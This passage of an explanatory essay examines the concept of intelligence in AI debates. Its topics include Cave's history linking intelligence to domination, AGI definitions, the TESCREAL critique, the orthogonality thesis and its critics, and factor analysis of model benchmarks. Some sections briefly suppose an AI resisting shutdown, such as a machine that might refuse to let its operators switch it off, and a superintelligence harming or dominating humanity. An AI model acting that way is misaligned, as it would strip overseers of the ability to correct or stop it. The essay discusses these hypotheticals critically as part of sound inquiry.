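Cave argues that these assumptions have a political history. It begins with Plato, who proposed in the *Republic* that philosophers should rule, and listed a good memory and quickness to learn among their qualifications. This was a radical alternative to the governments of his time. Aristotle used a similar idea to defend the existing order. In the *Politics* he argued that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that a person who lacks reason "is a slave by nature". He ranked men above women, people who work with their minds above people who work with their bodies, and humans above other animals, and thought that those ranked lower were better off under a master.

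For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power in other ways. Christians valued piety above mental ability, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or the will of God. Cave dates the revival of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century and gives two main political reasons for it. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson later called a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents, and European states needed a justification for conquering and enslaving other peoples.

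Colonisers used their technology to conquer, and also treated it as proof that they had superior minds. Cave quotes the historian Michael Adas, who writes that for Victorians such as the clergyman Frederic Farrar, the supposed backwardness of some peoples "explained and justified" their destruction. Farrar claimed that these peoples had not added "one iota" to the world's knowledge, arts or morals.

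In the nineteenth century, scientists looked for numbers to support the ranking. Galton supplied a scale and also wanted to discourage people he considered inferior from having children. Intelligence tests became the eugenics movement's main tool for deciding who was fit to reproduce. Terman predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences" in general intelligence and worried about the "unusually prolific breeding" of those he judged inferior.

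In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham used the American army's wartime test results to rank "Nordic" people above "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" people, with black Americans at the bottom. He also created the first SAT, the American college entrance test. Cave says he designed it to keep the leading universities mostly white. According to Cave, Brigham's work also contributed to racial segregation and to immigration laws that kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as Nazism gained strength. Historians disagree about how much Congress relied on the tests. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

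Cave claims that this history still affects how people think about AI. He does not conclude that intelligence tests are invalid, and he writes that the history does not discredit psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, as a whole. He takes no side on whether general intelligence exists, and he does not want people to stop using the word "intelligence".

### Five effects on the debate about AI

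Cave suggests five such effects. Hawking's sentence illustrates one of them, treating intelligence as the quality that matters most. Cave considers this false, and potentially harmful because it promotes a quality that privileged white men have long claimed for themselves.

The habit may also affect who works on AI. A 2015 study found that American academic disciplines that emphasise "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. In a 2010 study, managers in organisations that espoused meritocracy favoured men over women who performed equally well. Cave suggests that well-publicised statements about the supreme importance of intelligence will help to keep these groups out of AI. This is the best supported of the five effects he describes, although neither study examined AI companies.

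A third effect concerns the environment. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has said that he wants to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", and has named climate change as one of the problems it could solve. Cave connects this hope with an old belief that intelligence and technology exist to master nature. He worries that people who expect AI to solve the climate problem will feel less need to cut their consumption.

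Warnings about AI and jobs often concentrate on lawyers, journalists and scientists. Cave thinks this is partly because we regard intelligence as the mark of a professional, so a technology sold as intelligent seems to threaten professionals most. Poor and marginalised people then get less attention, although automated systems are more likely to harm them. Cave allows that professionals may have some reason to worry. They have more reason now than when he wrote in 2020, because language models can do much of the reading and writing in their jobs.

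The last effect is fear of superintelligence. People who have absorbed Aristotle's argument will expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. Cave thinks this expectation helps explain why the loudest voices on the subject belonged to affluent white men, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed in 2016. If they justify their position by their superior intelligence, they must yield it to a cleverer machine unless they abandon that justification.

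Cave's explanation is ingenious, but he offers little evidence for it. Affluent white men were prominent in AI research and philosophy generally, so they would have been among the people heard most on almost any question about AI. A survey could test his idea by comparing people who know the same amount about AI. If he is right, those who most strongly link intelligence with a right to rule should fear superintelligence most.

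### Choices inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find values in the definitions of AGI as well. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet this definition without being able to do the work of parents and other unpaid carers. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. A trading program that passed Suleyman's test might be unable to do this.

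In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI". They acknowledged that the models of the time were bad at arithmetic and at getting facts right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not explain why these weaknesses mattered less than the models' strengths, such as translation and writing code.

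Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think a definition could avoid such choices, but they object when people present the choices as purely technical. Their objection matters most when reasonable tests disagree, as Suleyman's and Wozniak's might. If a machine passed every proposed test, few people would care who had chosen the tests, but they could still ask whether the machine had been worth building.

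### The TESCREAL thesis

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) gives a more hostile account of the values behind AGI. It is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR research institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. DAIR's page for the paper presents it as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement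 to build it. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that the builders use the language of safety to avoid being held responsible. Jaiswal (2025), summarising their paper, highlights its objection to systems with "undefined" applications. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures.

Some of the historical links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Good had also considered breeding cleverer people in case machines fell short. But neither fact shows what AI researchers believe today. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper's terms, notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies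 accepts all their views. If so, the ideologies must influence these people indirectly, for instance through funding or shared assumptions. A historian would need to trace how.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label identifies something. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, and says a medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties have in common.

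However, Brennan denies that these people share a single creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes a factual disagreement for a moral one. Whatever their philosophy, whether people give AI priority over climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years.

Values affect how much risk people will accept and for what reward. Two people might agree that a machine has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a vast civilisation in space. They could still disagree about building it if only one thinks creating trillions of future people would compensate for the risk to those now alive.

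### Does a bad history count against an idea?

Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Chemistry owes a good deal to alchemy, but that is no reason to doubt chemistry. According to a post on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis, belief in a general factor of intelligence has historically gone together with scales of personal value and with policies such as forced sterilisation, but there is "of course no logical link" between the belief and the scales.

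Cave does not commit the fallacy. In a book review, *AI vs IQ*, he says he used to be sceptical about the singularity because its believers seemed to be projecting ancient fantasies of immortality and omnipotence onto it. He came to think this did not show they were wrong, since people dreamed of flying for thousands of years and now they can.

The history of a belief can still be a reason to trust it less. If we expect clever machines to dominate us only because our culture taught us that the clever dominate, our expectation is not good evidence that they will. But Chan and colleagues have independent reasons for expecting very capable AI to bring power, and Cave's history does not affect them.

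History matters more when a test depends on someone's judgement about what to count. The army's tests included questions about American brand names, so recent immigrants scored badly for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Brigham took their low scores as evidence of inferior minds. A researcher who knows this has good reason to ask who chose the tasks in an AI test and whose abilities they left out.

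Gebru and Torres would commit the fallacy if they argued that AGI is a bad goal because eugenicists admired intelligence. But their main claim is that old prejudices lead to harmful systems today, so they need evidence about current systems. They could support it by showing that systems built in pursuit of AGI harm marginalised groups more than systems built for defined tasks do.

### Separating intelligence from worth

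Defenders can reply that they do not equate intelligence with goodness. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world, including us, into paperclips. Anyone who accepts that such a machine is possible must accept that a more intelligent successor could be much worse than us.

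The thesis follows David Hume, who held that a person who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger need not be reasoning badly. Immanuel Kant thought that reason and morality belong together. *AI vs IQ* reviews a collection of responses to Chalmers in which most contributors follow Hume, but the physicist Frank Tipler sides with Kant and argues for the "inevitable goodness" of the singularity.

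The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to Moravec's assumption that machine successors would be progress, but it does not address the other assumptions. Someone could accept it and still believe that the more intelligent will rule, or that their interests count for more than ours. The thesis also depends on defining intelligence as skill at pursuing goals, whatever they are. If intelligence included good judgement about which goals to pursue, as it sometimes does in ordinary speech, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would be a contradiction.

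Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only what is possible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, accuses people who worry about AI of moving from this to a stronger claim that makes hostile AI seem likely. Bostrom wrote that an artificial mind "need not care" about loyalty, fairness or reputation as humans do. This means that nobody can take a machine's good behaviour for granted, but it doesn't mean that engineers who try to build a well-behaved machine will probably fail.

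### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that AI might lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if the word has a different meaning in each.

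In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the range of human mental abilities and more of them. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing. A machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same, so we cannot assume it would keep its original goal.

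In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at finding the means to a given goal. Go programs have this skill to a superhuman degree, but they are harmless because they consider nothing beyond the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why a machine that could work this out could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

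Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could ask whether its goal was a good one, but it would have to judge by its present goal, the only standard it has. A paperclip maximiser would therefore ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep the one it had.

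Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI that values ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser does. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

He also argues that a machine could reject moral claims without lacking intelligence. Greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so it would judge "killing all humans has negative utility" to be false if the killing did not affect its results.

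Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but does not rule it out. The chance that it is true lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence but does not eliminate it. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent without the Tall Order and zero with it, someone who gave the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true should put the overall risk at 14 per cent.

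Even a machine that followed the true morality might kill us. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. If so, the machine would have strong reasons to turn all matter, including our bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, he suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and other animals and using almost all the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

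Häggström's argument is convincing for a machine with a single fixed goal, since understanding a moral view does not require adopting it. A historian can explain the Ten Commandments without obeying them. But people usually have many conflicting desires and revise some in light of others. A machine with a similar mixture might revise its goals much as Müller and Cannon expect. Which kind of machine people will build is an engineering question that we cannot settle by defining intelligence.

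Defenders could also restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires a machine that is better than people at gaining and keeping power and has goals that conflict with ours. The machine need not excel in every domain, so it need not be superhuman at ethics.

### What the critics want instead

Some critics want the idea of intelligence to include wisdom. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considers understanding and wisdom part of real intelligence, and doubts that computation can produce either. In *Intelligence and the future of artificial intelligence*, Cave and Cammers-Goodwin (2024) discuss why the technology industry's ideal of intelligence leaves out attentiveness and concern for others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest treating the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and imagine machines that could disagree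 with the goals people give them.

Such a machine might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also refuse to let its operators switch it off. Its makers would have to trust its judgement. Wisdom would be much harder to test than success at a task, and they might mistake agreement with their own views for wisdom.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want the people AI will affect to help decide what it is for, through elected representatives, citizens' assemblies and other democratic methods. They doubt that it is enough for experts to be open about their choices. For example, developed countries submit 89 per cent of government reviews of the United Nations climate panel's summaries for policymakers, and most outsiders lack the training to turn published assumptions into alternatives.

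Following the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, they regard democracy as a kind of social intelligence, because it lets people raise problems and correct mistakes. Anderson cites a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but rules and customs limited their part in the groups, which became less fair and less efficient as a result. The example shows that excluding people can lead to worse decisions, but it is less clear that citizens' assemblies could keep up with AI research if it became much faster. An assembly in one country also could not bind developers in another.

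Sam Altman predicted in 2024 that AI would bring triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and discovering all of physics. That year Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for building AI data centres despite their energy use because we would miss our climate goals anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* replies that problems such as climate change and poverty are hard partly because they require many self-interested people to act differently. A superintelligence's solution would have to be acceptable to them as well as effective, and it might come too late. The paper concludes that making climate change worse now in the hope that a superintelligence will fix it later is an unacceptable gamble.

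The reply is stronger for some problems than for others. A much cheaper way to store electricity would reduce emissions without anyone having to make a sacrifice, and people would need even less persuading to accept a cure for a disease. But these are defined tasks of the kind Gebru and Torres recommend, and specialised systems might be enough for them. Anyone who wants to build a superintelligence to get better batteries or new drugs should explain why specialised systems would not be enough.

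## Do abilities rise together?

In its reply to Davis, MIRI left open whether a machine that gets better at programming also gets better at everything else. Whether specialised systems are enough depends partly on the answer. Researchers have mostly approached the question by giving many minds many tests and checking whether the same minds do well on all of them.

### People

Spearman's finding that children who do well on one test tend to do well on others has held up for more than a century. Two different tests of mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow the bell curve, about two-thirds of people above average on one are above average on the other. With no correlation, it would be half.

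The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) in a set of tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives about 40 per cent, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60. This share is the average of the tests' squared loadings on g. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the squares average 0.575, so g explains 57.5 per cent of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities that only some tests share, such as spatial skill, and from whatever is specific to each test.

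One dimension, g, accounts for roughly half of the measured differences between people. Burkart and colleagues report that g predicts school achievement and job performance better than any single narrower ability. Krakauer cites research in which independently built sets of tests produced estimates of g that correlated above 0.95.

Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and then help one another to grow. They compared the mind to a lake. If some lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more fish than others, an ecologist doesn't need to suppose that one hidden quality of the lake produces all three, because each may support the others. Their model is

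dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all j other than i

where xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ controls how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit that the brain's resources would set if the ability grew alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. People differ in their growth rates and limits, but M is the same for everyone.

Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and reasoning, and M is 0.25 in both directions. Each ability stops growing when it equals its own limit plus a quarter of the other ability. Someone with a limit of 10 for each ends up with 13.3 in both. Someone with a limit of 14 for memory and 10 for reasoning ends up with 17.6 and 14.4, so the extra capacity for memory has improved their reasoning too. If the two limits vary independently from person to person, and by the same amount, memory and reasoning will correlate at 0.47. That is about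 what psychologists find in real tests, even though the model contains no general factor.

If M were 1 or more in this example, the two abilities would raise each other without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues rule out such values as unrealistic for people.

The model predicts that g should get stronger during childhood, as abilities have time to influence one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) checked this in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. It found that g strengthened only slightly, until about age ten, and that much or all of the rise came from differences in how many tests each age group took. This counts against the model, though the paper acknowledges important limitations.

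The three explanations differ on what would happen if somebody improved a mind. If g is a single resource, such as the speed of nerve cells, increasing it should improve every ability. If abilities help one another, improving one will lift the others by an amount that depends on the links between them. If tests correlate only because they draw on overlapping skills, as Thomson suggested, a person could improve greatly at something outside the overlap and gain nothing elsewhere. All three predict positive correlations, so the correlations cannot show which is right.

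### Animals

A general factor in other species would suggest that abilities rise together even in brains quite unlike ours. Burkart and colleagues thought this would be surprising, because specialised skills, such as a good memory for where food is stored, should evolve more easily than a general ability, which depends on slow learning and on brain tissue that uses a lot of energy. They nevertheless concluded that the evidence from rodents and primates is consistent with general intelligence, though few primate studies had checked whether the statistical factor corresponds to flexible reasoning.

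Mice provide some of the best data. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice attempted five learning tasks and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance, much as in people. *A Modular Mind?* gives a wider range for mice, from 23 to 44 per cent. Most bird species studied so far show a similar pattern, but song sparrows' scores produced two factors, possibly because individual birds performed inconsistently from one year to the next.

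Several biologists and psychologists objected to what Burkart and colleagues inferred from such results. Arden and Zietsch (2017) argue, in the words of their title, that "An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence". They were also concerned about ranking species by cognitive ability. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that one can infer from it how a mind works or evolved. People with long arms usually have long legs, even though arms and legs are separate limbs. Similarly, a sick or frightened mouse may do badly at all five tasks without lacking a general ability to learn.

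Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that techniques for reducing many scores to a few factors can mislead when applied incorrectly. The team analysed the separate abilities directly, using data on which animals were related, and found genetic links that the usual techniques would have hidden.

These objections weaken the case for a general ability inside each animal. The studies also don't put different species on one scale, since they compare mice only with other mice and pigeons only with other pigeons.

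### Factor analysis with machines as subjects

Researchers apply the psychologists' method to AI by replacing people with models and mental tests with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most widely. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would widen the spread. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

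Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5. If the first component has a variance of 4.5, it explains 90 per cent of the total. When every pair of n benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the total variance. For ten benchmarks, that is 55 per cent if r is 0.5 and 82 per cent if r is 0.8. Factor analysis is similar but models only the variation that benchmarks share.

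Early studies disagreed about how many dimensions of ability there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also kept three components, but the first explained far more of the variation than the others. Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in a more recent set of models.

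| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33, 31 and 17 per cent by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80 per cent by the first component, about 97 by three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 per cent by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 per cent by one factor |

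The results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues tested barely more models than tasks, and their three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Their factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could underlie all three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

Burnell and colleagues also found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. With only 29 models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers can improve one ability while weakening another.

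### Why the machines' factor looks so strong

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on different tests, well above the human figure. One explanation they considered is that models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions, which reduces the random error in their scores. But even on the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Another is that the tests were less varied than those people take. None measured spatial ability, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, which makes them practically the same test.

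The models' ages are a bigger problem, because newer models are generally better at everything. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on a mathematics test, and 30 and 20 on a writing test. Two models from 2025 score 80 and 90 in mathematics, and 90 and 80 in writing. In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, yet the two tests correlate at 0.95 across all four models. A researcher who ignored the dates would conclude that mathematics and writing are almost the same ability.

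Krakauer tried to separate models by period. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance. On four benchmarks, its share falls from 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and then to 64 per cent among those released after that, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the last group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance whatever their scores were. Krakauer calls his results provisional.

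Ruan and colleagues offer the best early evidence that the general factor is more than a side effect of dates. Within each family of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training raised scores on the first component by about the same amount. The researchers could also predict how well GPT-4 would carry out long tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), forecasts of this kind were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size alone.

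The general factor in machines has a known cause, unlike human g. Making the same kind of model bigger and training it for longer improves most of its abilities at once. We can't infer from this what happens when a developer instead trains a model specifically to write programs or do AI research.

### Epoch's index, and what is left over

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the general factor to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

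score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 would be expected to score 50 per cent, one at 160 would score 73 per cent and one at 170 would score 88. If the same models have taken an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare models released years apart that never took the same test.

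The numbers on the ECI scale are set by convention, as with IQ. The S-shaped curve means that each ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on any one benchmark by the same amount, but a different curve would space the scores differently. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that equal steps on the index can't be read as equal steps in ability, so the ECI can only rank models.

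Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the index leaves out. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from those of similar models. Every benchmark counts positively towards the first component, which explains about half the variance. This is much less than in most of the earlier studies, perhaps because the newer benchmarks are more varied and include operating a computer and understanding video. The other half may not consist of separate abilities, since the second component is the only other one larger than random data would produce.

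The second component is borderline. Models score highly on it if they are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the bottom five. Epoch attributes this to Anthropic's decision to focus on programming and other practical work.

Epoch distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so developers can only raise all abilities together. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and models improve across the board because developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude was skilled at programming but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch treats as slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending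 on training data for particular industries, though models might still apply what they learn from such data to other tasks.

Machines could become superhuman at most things even if abilities don't automatically rise together. But each ability would then need its own data and money, and a machine that had mastered AI research would still have to build the others one at a time.

### Uneven profiles

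In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities, which they took from a leading theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. Krakauer explains that they defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so multiplying its ten scores instead of adding them would give a total of zero.

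Models released since then are still uneven, but less so. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that Epoch considered the test exhausted. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people have solved. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent on it in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the test's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view.

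So a model that could solve almost every problem in a collection too hard for nearly all humans still failed more than a third of a test that people can do, when tested under standard conditions. But the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months shows that such a gap can close quickly. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra improved because its general ability rose or because OpenAI had worked on that kind of puzzle.

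### Where humans fit

Even if one dimension explained all the differences among models, humans might not fit on it. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a science exam, and 20, 40 and 60 on visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, so the first component explains 100 per cent of the variance. A person scores 25 on the exam and 95 on the puzzles. Adding the two scores gives the models 60, 100 and 140 and the person 120, which puts the person between the second and third models. But a model with a total of 120 on the same line would score 70 on the exam and 50 on the puzzles. Estimating the person's scores from their total in this way would give an exam score 45 points too high and a puzzle score 45 points too low.

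The line fits the models because their developers built them in similar ways and trained them on much the same text. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that a general factor describes the group tested and does not measure how general any one member is. Researchers also cannot properly compare ability estimates from different groups, even if the groups took the same tests.

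Real scores resemble the example. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on Epoch's scale. Most people get nearly everything right on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles and on VPCT, a test of predicting where a ball will land after rolling down some ramps. On GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science, they do little better than guessing. Many models showed the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent people being ahead of a model on the first kind of test and behind it on the second, so the lab used four dimensions. The four-dimensional version predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a one-dimensional version did.

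Comparing models with nine levels of human skill, from the average person to committees of experts, the lab found that:

- on scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models had passed every human level, though the lab thinks this reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science
- on long practical tasks such as software work, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026
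- on abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts
- on older question-and-answer tests, nobody had tried the latest models.

The data behind these comparisons are thin. Only 6 per cent of the table's cells contained a score, and the human levels for practical tasks depended on a handful of measurements. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those the best models were still below the average person at puzzles. The lab finished its analysis just before Astra's results came out. None of the four dimensions covers physical chores such as Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

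### What would settle it

An experiment could distinguish between Epoch's two worlds better than correlations can. Researchers would train one of two copies of a model further on AI research alone, then give both copies a wide range of unrelated tests. If the trained copy also became much better at persuasion, planning a journey and judging where a ball will land, then abilities do rise together in the way defenders of the explosion need. If it improved only at research and closely related work, the critics would be right that each ability has to be built separately. The tests would have to be unlike anything in the models' training data, but Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what that data contains.

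Comparing many models of the same age and size would also help. If the first component still explained most of the variance, that would be evidence for a general ability, because differences in date or scale could not account for it. If its share of the variance kept falling, as results from Krakauer's four models tentatively suggest, that would be evidence for specialisation.

Humans and machines would belong on one scale if they found the same tasks hard, but at present too many tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. That could change if machines became as good at the puzzles as they are at the exams. A machine could beat the best people on all four dimensions whether or not there was a common scale.

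## Why humans outdid other apes

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago. Humans have since reached the moon, while chimpanzees still live in African forests. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes the moon landing to human intelligence.

If a modest change in an ape's brain had such large effects, a further improvement in a machine might leave us as far behind as we left the chimpanzees. Critics reply that no human could get to the moon alone. They think the decisive change came when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge, without which even a very good brain achieves little.

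### Returns on better brains

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He also thinks big gains in ability don't always require exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors' brains did not have to become a hundred times larger.

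Yudkowsky makes a similar point about time. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years ago and our own species about 300,000 years ago. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to us should have taken far longer than the one before it, but it didn't. He infers that a mind able to redesign itself, if good enough to get started, should improve explosively because each gain would speed up the search for the next.

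Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and acknowledges that natural selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time. If so, the steady pace depended on increasing selection pressure, much as Moore's law depended on increasing research effort.

Yudkowsky also bases an argument on the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If extra thinking had been of little use to our ancestors, natural selection would have favoured such mutations and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so extra thinking must have kept improving survival and reproduction enough to justify the energy it used. This is good evidence that better brains were useful, but not of what they were useful for. A large brain may have been worth the energy mainly because there was so much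 to learn from other people. The growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for size in very recent evolution.

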